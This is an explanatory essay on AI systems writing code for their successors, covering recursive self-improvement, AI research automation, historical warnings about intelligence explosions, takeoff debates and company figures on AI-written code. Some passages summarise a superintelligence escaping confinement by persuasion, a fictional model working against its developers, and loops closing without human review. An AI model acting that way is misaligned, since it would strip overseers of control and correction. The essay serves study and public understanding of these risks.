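# AI systems that write the code for their successors, and the self-improvement threshold

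## What it means for AI to build AI

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models, called frontier models. Each company follows each model with a more capable successor, often within months. By 2026, these companies were making heavy use of their existing models to develop new ones, having them write programs, run experiments and interpret the results, and this work was commonly described as "AI building AI". The phrase covers very different situations. In a thin sense, it applies to an engineer who designs a program in full detail and has a model write the code. It also applies to a company, so far hypothetical, where a model plans, trains and releases a better model without human involvement.

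Much of the interest in the phrase comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which is then better at building AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* stresses in its definition that the improved version goes on to make further improvements. If each round strengthens the next enough, the result could be an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

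Writers disagree on how much AI has to do before the term "recursive self-improvement" applies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a news column, applies it to AI that contributes to faster AI research, with people still doing much of the work. The technical literature has a similar problem. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) cover systems ranging from those that revise their own answers to those that conduct AI research. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, which is already industrial practice, from the open-ended kind, and criticize the usual vocabulary for conflating the two.

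### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces in response to any input text. People, and now AI systems, write a training program that adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well. When a developer reports that AI wrote the code for its next model, the developer means the training program, the software that prepares the data, the tests, and the tools that keep the computers running. The companies are not describing a running model that rewrites its own parameters.

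Developers start by collecting enormous quantities of text, removing junk and duplicates, and deciding how much of each kind of text to keep. Chan, Winter and colleagues name internet text and demonstrations by human experts as the traditional sources of data, and expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Developers also increasingly use existing models to generate training data.

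Engineers then write or revise the training program and start pretraining. The program shows the model a passage, the model predicts the next word or word fragment, and the program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right prediction more likely. Over a full run, the model makes trillions of these predictions, spread across many thousands of chips. Training runs can take three months or more, and someone has to monitor them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring large runs as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and on-the-fly interventions.

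A pretrained model can continue a text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers change that partly through reinforcement learning. They set the model tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a faulty program to repair. The model makes many attempts, a scorer marks them, and the training program shifts the parameters so that whatever led to high marks becomes more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. In a field like biology, Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, the feedback may have to come from the physical world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. (The tidy sequence is itself a simplification. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) warns that training is far more complicated than pretraining followed by "post-training", the usual label for everything that comes after.)

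A full-size training run costs too much to use for testing every idea, so researchers train small models with and without a proposed change and use the difference to estimate its effect at full size. They also write evaluations to measure a model's abilities and behaviour, including those the developer doesn't want. Then someone decides what to try next, what to scale up and what to release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of AI research as a labour-intensive effort to get one new improvement into a core model, where a failure at any step can delay the whole process.

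Nearly every stage of building an AI system involves code, but writing code is only part of the work at each stage. Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks has six phases, which OpenAI gives as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Writing code falls mostly under "build", which also includes making datasets. OpenAI used these phases to sort the output of its own coding agents (models that edit files, run programs and correct their own work over many steps). It found that output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

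Some of what remains is not code. Compute, meaning the chips and the time on them, is the clearest example, since even an excellent training program can't train anything without it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites an estimate by leading researchers that if the most brilliant people in the world all worked at one frontier company, but with a hundredth of the compute, there would probably be less progress than there is today. Data is another example, since a program can filter or generate text, but whether the model learns anything useful from it depends on the text.

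Research judgement means choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Models could in principle acquire it, and Anthropic suggests that they might, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. But the company also reports large gaps between its models and skilled humans in choosing goals. Judgement and coding are separate skills, so progress in coding is at best indirect evidence of progress in judgement.

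### Five claims in one phrase

Someone who states that AI builds its successor could be making any of these claims:

1. **AI writes much of the code.** The usual measure is the code share, the fraction of a developer's new or merged code that AI wrote, by the developer's own count.
2. **AI makes researchers more productive.** The measure is uplift: how many times more a person or team produces with AI than they would without it.
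3. **AI carries out research tasks.** A person hands over a question and gets back a result, and AI takes the steps in between.
4. **AI speeds up progress as a whole.** Models improve at a higher rate than in an earlier period (acceleration), and AI is the reason.
5. **AI closes the loop.** No step in AI development depends on human work or human decisions.

An imaginary change to a training program shows how far apart these are. The program feeds documents to the model in random order. Holding the most difficult documents back until late in the run would give a slightly better model for the same compute, and would take about fifty lines of code.

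In the first version of the story, a researcher works out the whole scheme herself and explains it to a coding agent. The agent writes the fifty lines, which she reads and merges. By the company's count, AI wrote all of this code. But if explaining and checking took her an hour each, and she could have typed the lines herself in two hours, AI's share of the code has risen without any increase in her output. The share would rise further still if the agent wrote five hundred lines where fifty would do. Anthropic gives a similar caution about its own figures, saying that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the growth in lines per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

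Suppose a better agent gets the fifty lines right at the first attempt, writes the test scripts and repairs a job that crashed overnight. The researcher finishes in a day what used to take a working week, so her uplift on this project is five. But AI has not carried out a research task, because she asked the question, set up the comparison, decided how small the test models could be and read the results. A faster cluster or a good assistant engineer might have saved her some of the same days without doing the research.

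In the next version, she asks only whether the order of the documents matters. The agent plans the comparison, trains a dozen small models, notices that one failed because of a bug, reruns it and reports a small but consistent gain. This is research by most standards. It resembles the automated "research intern" that OpenAI said in September 2026 it had achieved, by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

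(The five claims are not quite a ladder, by the way. An agent could carry out the whole experiment and leave the researcher no more productive, if she had to redo half of it before she could believe the answer. The technical report *ZGCM-1* (2026), in which a model's developers rate AI's autonomy across their own research and development, carries a note that its levels describe autonomy and not productivity or the quality of the output.)

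The agent's result does not by itself bring a better model any sooner. The gain appeared in small models and might vanish in a large one. Checking that takes a larger run, but the cluster is full and forty other agents have also reported promising gains, so people have to choose among them. The final training run takes as long as it did before, and the successor arrives on the old schedule with the usual amount of improvement, even though AI carried out some of the research.

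Amdahl's law, from computing, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the process becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose that coding and small experiments took up 40 per cent of the time between an idea and its place in a finished model, and that AI makes them ten times faster. The whole process then becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, times faster. Even if coding and small experiments took no time, the speedup would be only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. Anthropic reports that it has already seen this effect, with human review of code as a new bottleneck.

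Research is less rigid than the formula, since people who save time on one step may reorganise the others around it. How much uplift it takes to speed up research as a whole is therefore debatable. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress through this channel would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a far smaller speed-up of research labour would be enough.

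Suppose the company clears its bottlenecks. It tests many more ideas, the reordered documents go into the next model along with thirty other improvements, and that model arrives in half the usual time. AI has accelerated progress, but people decided that data order was worth investigating, approved the large run and will decide whether to release the model. According to a summary by Globaia, the independent evaluator METR found something like this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026: progress was faster, mainly because AI was helping researchers, but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training.

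The self-improvement loop closes only when people no longer take part in it. In such a loop, a model might review the results of the last training run and identify the document order as a possible problem. Other models run the experiments and review the code. The system then commits the cluster to a full run, evaluates the new model and puts it to work on the next one. Pistillo and colleagues call this condition complete handoff. Their strict test requires AI agents to develop their own successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorization. *ZGCM-1* similarly defines full autonomy as the point where AI also identifies the research objectives instead of working within objectives that people have set.

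Two borderline cases make the test hard to apply. In the first, AI might do all the work in one line of research, such as the ordering of data, but not in the rest of the company. Pistillo and colleagues note that company-wide averages can hide this. In the second, a person might keep the formal power to approve every large run but approve whatever the agents propose, so the loop would still be open only formally.

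The loop could close without causing an intelligence explosion. If compute ran short or easy improvements ran out, progress could be slow, with each successor only a little better than the last. Epoch AI argues that, on some definitions, an explosion could also start well before full automation, because AI would already be making researchers substantially more productive.

The distinction matters because the evidence supports some of these claims much better than others. Several frontier developers report that AI writes most of their new code, yet Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Pistillo and colleagues reported that, as of November 2026, humans still set the high-level direction and made the consequential go/no-go decisions.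 No developer claims a closed loop. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* records that some observers see the early stages of a self-improvement loop in the same tools that others consider more mundane, and part of that disagreement probably comes from people testing different claims. The choice of claim also affects when a rule would apply. METR (2026) objected to a risk report by Anthropic partly because its argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and a rule that applied only once the loop had closed would have the same gap. A rule based only on the share of code written by AI would already apply to a researcher who spends as much time using the AI as it saves her in typing.

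## What the warnings named as the point for alarm

Most of the warnings that made self-improvement a central worry about AI set a threshold far beyond AI writing a large share of its successors' code. The oldest of the famous ones is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1966, often cited as 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

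Programming falls under "all the intellectual activities", but Good does not single it out. His argument doesn't need the whole of his condition, because a machine that designed machines better than anyone would start the same sequence even if it were mediocre at everything else. Good gave a sufficient condition for an explosion and left open whether a weaker one would do. The argument does need superiority in design. It gives no reason to expect an explosion from a machine that carries out other people's designs, no matter how much of the code it writes. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good gives the machines of his day the advantage in routine calculation and man the advantage in imagination.

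Good was also not sounding an alarm. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and most of what follows concerns how one might do it, with long sections on meaning, recall and information retrieval. He thought it more probable than not that someone would succeed within the twentieth century. His caution takes up half a sentence: the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". (He seems to have changed his mind. James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* quotes an autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should have read "extinction".)

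Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. His condition is that an intelligence greater than ours drives progress, whether or not it is an AI. His four routes to it include large computer networks together with their users, people closely coupled to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

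Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman intellect, and that fast progress without it would bring only a glut of technical riches. He quoted a recollection that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of accelerating technology approaching a "singularity", but objected that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

Vinge's essay treats the automation of technical work as a symptom of the approaching singularity. Programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design already spared people most low-level drudgery, he wrote, and automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs. If the singularity never came, hardware improvement would level off because people had failed to automate the complex design work needed to sustain it. Vinge's runaway therefore requires automated design, but the two are not the same. A coding agent that works to a researcher's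 instructions looks more like his drafting software than like his superhuman intellect.

Vinge doubted that people would stop at the threshold. He expected the triggering event to be a surprise, perhaps even to researchers who thought they were only adjusting some parameters. He expected laws against it to fail, because automation's economic and military advantages were so large that a ban would only ensure someone else got there first. He didn't trust confinement either, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. He thought people could still influence the initial conditions, and he recommended more work on combining human and machine abilities.

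### Programs that improve themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave programming a much more central role. In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), he described a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. It would start out less capable than its programmers and take over more and more of the work of improving itself. Unlike the frontier models of 2026, it would edit its own code as it ran.

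A seed AI has to be able to program. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed giving it a "codic" modality, something like a sense for code, so that it would perceive the structure of a program roughly as people perceive a visual scene. He wanted someone to build such an AI, with its goals worked out in advance so that it would stay friendly to people as it changed.

For Yudkowsky, the important point comes when an AI understands its own design well enough that each improvement helps it find more. He does not treat the ability to write code as the trigger, and he later illustrated the difference with Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980. Eurisko modified itself in a limited way, revising its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for finding new ones. It stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements.

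Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the most explicit threshold in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it the crossover, the point beyond which further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by work that others do on it (quoted in *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group). The crossover depends on how much the system contributes to its own improvement, so a system could reach it without surpassing the best human researchers if enough copies of it were doing ordinary work. In that respect, Bostrom's condition is weaker than Good's.

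Bostrom puts the idea into a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, both from people and from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort the next improvement takes. Suppose that people contribute ten units of effort a year, that the two kinds of effort simply add up, and that recalcitrance stays constant. At the crossover, the system also contributes ten units, and improvement runs at twice the speed people would manage alone. Beyond that point, most of the effort comes from the system and grows as it improves, though the speed doesn't jump at the crossover itself. When the system contributes ninety units, improvement runs at ten times the human speed, and people supply only a tenth of the effort.

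That example depends heavily on the assumption that efforts add up. In the imaginary experiment on the order of training documents, the researcher asked the question and the agent ran the comparison. The experiment wouldn't have happened without her, and she wouldn't have had a result, at least not that week, without the agent, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement to credit to each. A company can count lines of code and find that AI wrote nine in ten of them, but it has no similar way to measure whether AI "mainly" drove the improvement. The crossover also moves, because if people become better at research, through better tools or organisation, a system has to contribute more to overtake them.

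A commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion regretted that Bostrom gave no quantitative sense of where the crossover lies. The commenter also doubted that growing effort would lead to a runaway, because effort rises on all sorts of projects that attract interest, and no project has as a result come to rival the rest of the world in producing what it needs. Bostrom recommended solving the problem of controlling such a system before anyone builds it. This advice doesn't depend on knowing exactly where the crossover is.

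### Warnings that do name code

The clearest statement that nobody should have taught AI to program comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. He said this twice in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4.

In a clip from a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, titled *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark says that many safety researchers had warned for years about the most dangerous things one can do with an AI. The first was to teach it to write code, because that is "the first step towards recursive self-improvement", which could take AI from the human level to much higher ones. "Oops, we've done that," he adds. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) later put "Don't teach it to code" at the top of a list of four rules for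 powerful AI, because coding "facilitates recursive self-improvement". The other rules were not to connect it to the internet, not to give it a public API (an interface that lets outside programs use the model), and not to start an arms race. Tegmark wrote that industry had broken all four.

The words are Tegmark's, but he presents the rule as other people's. His essay includes it in the "conventional past wisdom" on avoiding an intelligence explosion, though it is hard to say whose wisdom that was. In the interview, he links the advice to keep AI off the internet with Yudkowsky, and the advice to keep it from learning human psychology with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but he doesn't attribute the rule on code to anyone. Good and Vinge don't state such a rule, and Yudkowsky's early plan depended on breaking it. Safety researchers may well have given the advice in talks and conversation,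 but the evidence for a long-standing, widely shared warning against teaching AI to code is weaker than Tegmark's phrasing suggests.

Retellings have also changed the reason for the rule. *The case for halting AI development*, a summary of the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains it as a way to stop AI systems from creating other software. That worry is much broader than self-improvement and would cover a model that writes a web page. Futurism's report on the essay simply says Tegmark argued that people shouldn't have taught AI how to code.

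Tegmark's own wording is more careful than either version. "First step" and "facilitates" describe a precaution to be taken well before the danger. He says the explosion itself begins when artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes on the task of discovering better AI architectures, with no human needed in the loop. He expected the number of people involved to fall gradually to zero, and thought the time for each doubling of progress might then shrink from years to weeks or hours. A model that writes code for a human researcher breaks Tegmark's rule but does not meet his condition for an explosion.

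His essay also lowers Good's threshold, perhaps without his noticing. He quotes Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine, which had to far surpass the cleverest person at everything, and adds that this is "what we now call AGI". But a few paragraphs earlier he defines AGI as AI that can learn and perform most intellectual tasks that humans can, explicitly including AI development. I suspect this shift in the supposed starting point of the explosion, from vastly superhuman ability in 1966 to roughly human ability in 2023, matters more than any single prediction.

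*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. The first major milestone is the "superhuman coder", which the scenario places in March 2027. One of the supporting forecasts defines the term. With 5 per cent of its compute, the company must be able to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must complete the coding tasks of AI research at thirty times the speed of the best engineer. The definition includes running experiments but explicitly excludes devising them or deciding which matter most.

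A code share of 100 per cent would not establish this, since it doesn't measure how fast the agents work or how many there are. In the scenario, reaching the milestone speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (improvement in training methods, as opposed to the amount of compute) only about fourfold, because experiments still need compute and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. Progress accelerates much more with the next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain makes about a year's progress every week.

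The crisis in *AI 2027* comes in October 2027, when a leaked memo reveals evidence that the newest model is working against its developers. The characters raise the alarm over this evidence rather than over coding. Superhuman coding matters in the scenario mostly because it leads to more dangerous AI sooner. After the leak, the company has to choose between racing on and slowing down, and the scenario has an ending for each choice. *AI 2027* is a forecast and does not endorse the slower ending as a policy.

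By the spring of 2026 this vocabulary had reached the general press. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) drew on an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, "AI Is Starting to Build Better AI", in which a researcher said true self-improving systems were "right around the corner". Semafor noted that new coding models can debug themselves and optimize their own architectures, and that humans were still in the loop. It also reported a survey from the year before, in which 23 of 25 AI experts thought that an intelligence explosion could follow from automated AI research, and 20 considered the danger both severe and urgent. The experts' warning concerned automated research, which includes more than coding, although the news that prompted the article was largely about coding models.

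### A sudden jump or a gradual rise

How useful any of these conditions would be as a warning depends on what the approach to them looks like. This was a large part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject in 2008 on the blog they then shared. (They had known each other's views for a while. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, preserve a mailing-list exchange in which both of them took part, along with Vinge.)

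The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as a book, opens with an invented company called UberTool. It wants money from investors to develop a set of tools that are good at improving one another, and it plans to keep the tools to itself until its costs are low enough to suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. The example deliberately leaves out AI, because people have always used tools to make better tools, and no workshop has yet come to dominate the world by doing so. Hanson compares UberTool with Douglas Engelbart's group, which built pioneering computer tools in the 1960s, partly in order to build better ones. The group's work changed computing, but other people made most of the money from it.

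Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would have to do something on the same order as the invention of animal or human brains. An AI that improves its own thinking changes the thing that does the improving, whereas better tools leave the toolmaker's mind unchanged. He argued that such a loop should either fizzle out or run away. Steady improvement would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

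He illustrated the suddenness with the first nuclear reactor, where a very small change in the number of neutrons each fission sets off separates a chain reaction that dies down from one that grows. If each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements, and *k* is 0.9994, one improvement eventually yields about 1,670 in all, counting itself, and then the process stops. If *k* is 1.0006, the process continues as long as *k* stays there. Someone watching the AI's abilities just below the critical point would see no sign of how much they were about to change.

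*AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on the subject, records two more of Yudkowsky's reasons. One is that there may be large resource overhangs, meaning existing resources, such as computing hardware, that a capable AI could suddenly put to use. The other is that the small genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans made humans far more capable, so a modest change to an AI's design might have a similar effect. Both are arguments from analogy or possibility. The commenters on Bostrom's book had a fair reply to the first, which was that developers who could profit from spare hardware, or from text their systems hadn't yet processed, would probably have used them before reaching a human-level system.

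Hanson expected most improvement to come from many small innovations spread over many organisations that trade with and copy one another. He thought software would get better as hardware became cheaper, software libraries grew and programmers learned more tricks, and that others would soon use any good trick that one project found. He took seriously the idea that the whole economy could move to a far faster rate of growth, as it had with farming and then with industry, but he doubted that one project could get there alone and leave everyone else behind. *Superintelligence 6* notes that he made the same objection to Bostrom's book six years later.

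Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, was among the people most worried about AI, but he argued that takeoff would be gradual. His essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output has lately taken a couple of decades to double, so even this slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history.

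Christiano argued that before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Developers would use the mediocre version as soon as it was worth using, progress would speed up a little, and the great version would arrive in a world that the mediocre one had already changed. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would come before an intelligence explosion, but he thought the explosion itself very likely. He said he agreed with the central thesis of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 paper on the returns an AI would get from investing its intelligence in improving itself.

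One objection to Christiano is that a determined person can nearly always find some measure, after the fact, on which a change looks smooth. Another is that how smooth a change looks depends on who is watching. DeepMind's staff saw its Go-playing program AlphaGo improve step by step, while most of the public saw computers go from weak at Go to beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a week in March 2016. If a developer kept its best models for internal use, progress in AI research could also look gradual to its staff and sudden to everyone else.

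The two shapes lead to different advice about when to be alarmed. If Yudkowsky is right, precautions have to be in place well before any visible milestone, because the last one before the jump may look unremarkable. He argued in a 2017 essay that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. If Christiano is right, there should be plenty of milestones. AI that writes most of the code but chooses few of the experiments is close to what "mediocre at self-improvement" would look like. But each step would resemble the one before it, so someone has to decide in advance which ones should cause alarm. I think Christiano better describes how AI entered AI research, but we can't tell from the early part of the path whether a jump comes later.

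Hardly any of these authors tied the need for action to the amount of code that AI writes:

| Author | Date | Condition | Response urged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1966 | A machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, machine design included | Build it early, if it will help people control it |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes, drives progress | Shape the initial conditions, since prevention will fail |
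| Yudkowsky | 2001–2008 | An AI understands its own design well enough for each improvement to lead to more | Settle its goals beforehand |
| Hanson | 2008 | No threshold that one project crosses alone; growth speeds up across the economy | Ask for strong evidence before believing in a local takeover |
| Bostrom | 2014 | The system's own work drives most of its improvement | Solve the control problem beforehand |
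| Christiano | 2018 | No single point; mediocre self-improvement comes before great | None in the essay |
| Tegmark | 2023 | Teaching AI to code is a first step; the explosion begins when AGI improves AI without people | Don't teach it to code; slow down to gain time for safety |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | AI outdoes the best coders in speed and numbers, and later the best researchers | None; it is a forecast |

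## From autocomplete to agents: how AI came to write most of the code

In April 2023, Tegmark complained that companies had already taught AI to write code. At the time, models mostly finished lines that people had begun or wrote short pieces of code on request. Three years later, AI was writing most of the new code at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, by the companies' own counts, though the meaning of "writing" had changed several times in between.

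### From finishing a line to running a team

Programmers had autocomplete long before they had language models. Editors offered to finish the names of variables and functions by applying fixed rules about the programming language, which Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022) describes as the conventional method. In the summer of 2021, OpenAI and GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, introduced Copilot. GitHub built it into the editor using Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on public code. Codex treated a program as text to continue, so it could suggest whole lines or functions that no rule covered. The programmer pressed a key to accept the suggestion or kept typing.

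A suggestion is useless once the programmer has typed past it, so these tools relied on small, fast models and short outputs. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google capped its internal tool's output at 128 tokens (words or word fragments). In March 2025, the average suggestion that Google's engineers accepted added 62 characters, perhaps fifteen seconds of typing. The model had no way to test whether the code it suggested worked.

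Chat assistants, starting with OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022, wrote code from a description instead of completing a half-written line. Their developers had trained the underlying models to follow instructions. The models could also be larger and their answers longer, because people will wait longer for an answer than for an autocomplete suggestion. But the programmer still had to copy the code into her editor, run it and, if it failed, paste the error message back into the chat. The assistant had access only to the parts of the program she pasted in. Anthropic dates this stage of its own work to 2023–2025.

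Coding agents took over copying and running the code. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI reused the name Codex for its own agent. The model in an agent still produces text, but a surrounding program, often called a harness, treats some of that text as commands to open a file, change lines or run the tests. The harness feeds the results back to the model, which writes the next command. This continues until the tests pass or the agent stops.

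An agent can do much longer jobs if it can check its own work. If a job takes fifty steps and a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the whole job without an error in about 8 per cent of attempts (0.95 to the power of 50). If running its code lets it find and fix nine in ten of its errors, it gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time and completes about 78 per cent of attempts. Real errors are less independent than this calculation assumes, but a small gain per step can greatly improve the chance of finishing a long job.

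Anthropic gives an example of what an agent can do that autocomplete can't. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days.

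By 2026, agents were also passing work to other agents. One agent divides up a job, starts others with their own instructions and combines their results. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), wrote that engineers were orchestrating "fully autonomous digital task forces". "Fully autonomous" overstates the agents' independence, since engineers set the tasks and approve the code. At Anthropic, agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

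The new way of working spread well beyond the AI companies, judging by activity on GitHub. Anthropic reports that the site recorded about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

### Time horizons

These stages differ mainly in how much work a person can hand over at once, which METR measures with a model's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, though the model may finish them in minutes.

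Anthropic gives the horizon as about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The last increase is eightfold, or three doublings in a year, which fits Anthropic's statement that the horizon now doubles roughly every four months. In the earlier trend, it doubled every seven months. The exact values depend on the tasks and the method. METR's January 2026 table, based on a revised set of tasks, lists one hour for Sonnet 3.7.

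These horizons roughly match how people used the models. When a model had a four-minute horizon, it made sense to ask it for a snippet and check the result. By the time Claude Code came out, Claude's horizon was about an hour, so people could sensibly hand over a small repair.

The measure has since reached its upper limit. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and it considers values above that unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the data don't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent, so horizons of twenty hours and two hundred hours could look much the same. Adding longer tasks is expensive because skilled people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

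A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for most work that nobody checks. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80 per cent reliability, but the horizon at that level is shorter. The horizon measures what a model can do on test tasks, not how much of a company's code it writes, and the only figures for that come from the companies.

### The companies' figures

Google has the longest public series of figures on AI-generated code. In October 2024, Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then "reviewed and accepted", as Computer Weekly quoted him. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives a figure of around 30 per cent for 2025. Pichai's own later figures are 50 per cent for autumn 2025 and 75 per cent for April 2026.

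At Anthropic, AI's share of the code started lower and rose faster. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025 and more than 80 per cent of the code merged (accepted into the shared codebase) in May 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude made more than 90 per cent of contributions to the codebase in September, according to the company's 26 October 2026 filing for a stock market listing (Anthropic, 2026).

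*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's models authored or co-authored about 80 per cent of its code. A year earlier, in April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI wrote 20 to 30 per cent of the code in some projects, TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports.

All four companies sell AI coding tools, so high figures are good advertising. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) relays this point about Anthropic and adds that the company warns investors in its prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. But a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal liability, which is a reason to trust the prospectus figure more than one given on stage.

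### How to count AI's share

Google's two 2024 figures for AI's share of its code can't be compared directly. In June, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that AI completed 50 per cent of code characters, excluding pasted text from the calculation. Four months later, Pichai put AI's share of new code at just over a quarter but didn't explain how it was calculated. The lower figure doesn't mean that Google's engineers had stopped using AI.

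Tabachnyk and colleagues later worked out the share both ways. Their basic formula is:

share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + typed characters + pasted characters)

For March 2025, this gives 28.7 per cent. Excluding pasted characters from the denominator raises the share to 70.6 per cent for the same engineers and the same four weeks. Together, the two results imply that of every 100 characters entered, about 29 came from accepted suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting, not counting very large pastes and whole files. The lower figure shows how much of the text entering the editor comes from the completion tool, and the higher one shows how much typing the tool replaces. Pichai's figure of around 30 per cent for 2025 is close to the lower one, so he may have used a similar rule.

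AI's share of the code can also rise even if the model does not improve. When Google's engineers changed how their tool stored and reused suggestions so that more appeared in time, the share rose by 41 per cent relative to its previous level.

Human edits also complicate the count. Google's formula counts characters as AI-written once an engineer accepts them, and counts her corrections as typing. If she accepts sixty characters, deletes them and types sixty of her own, the formula attributes half the characters to AI, even though none of its text remains.

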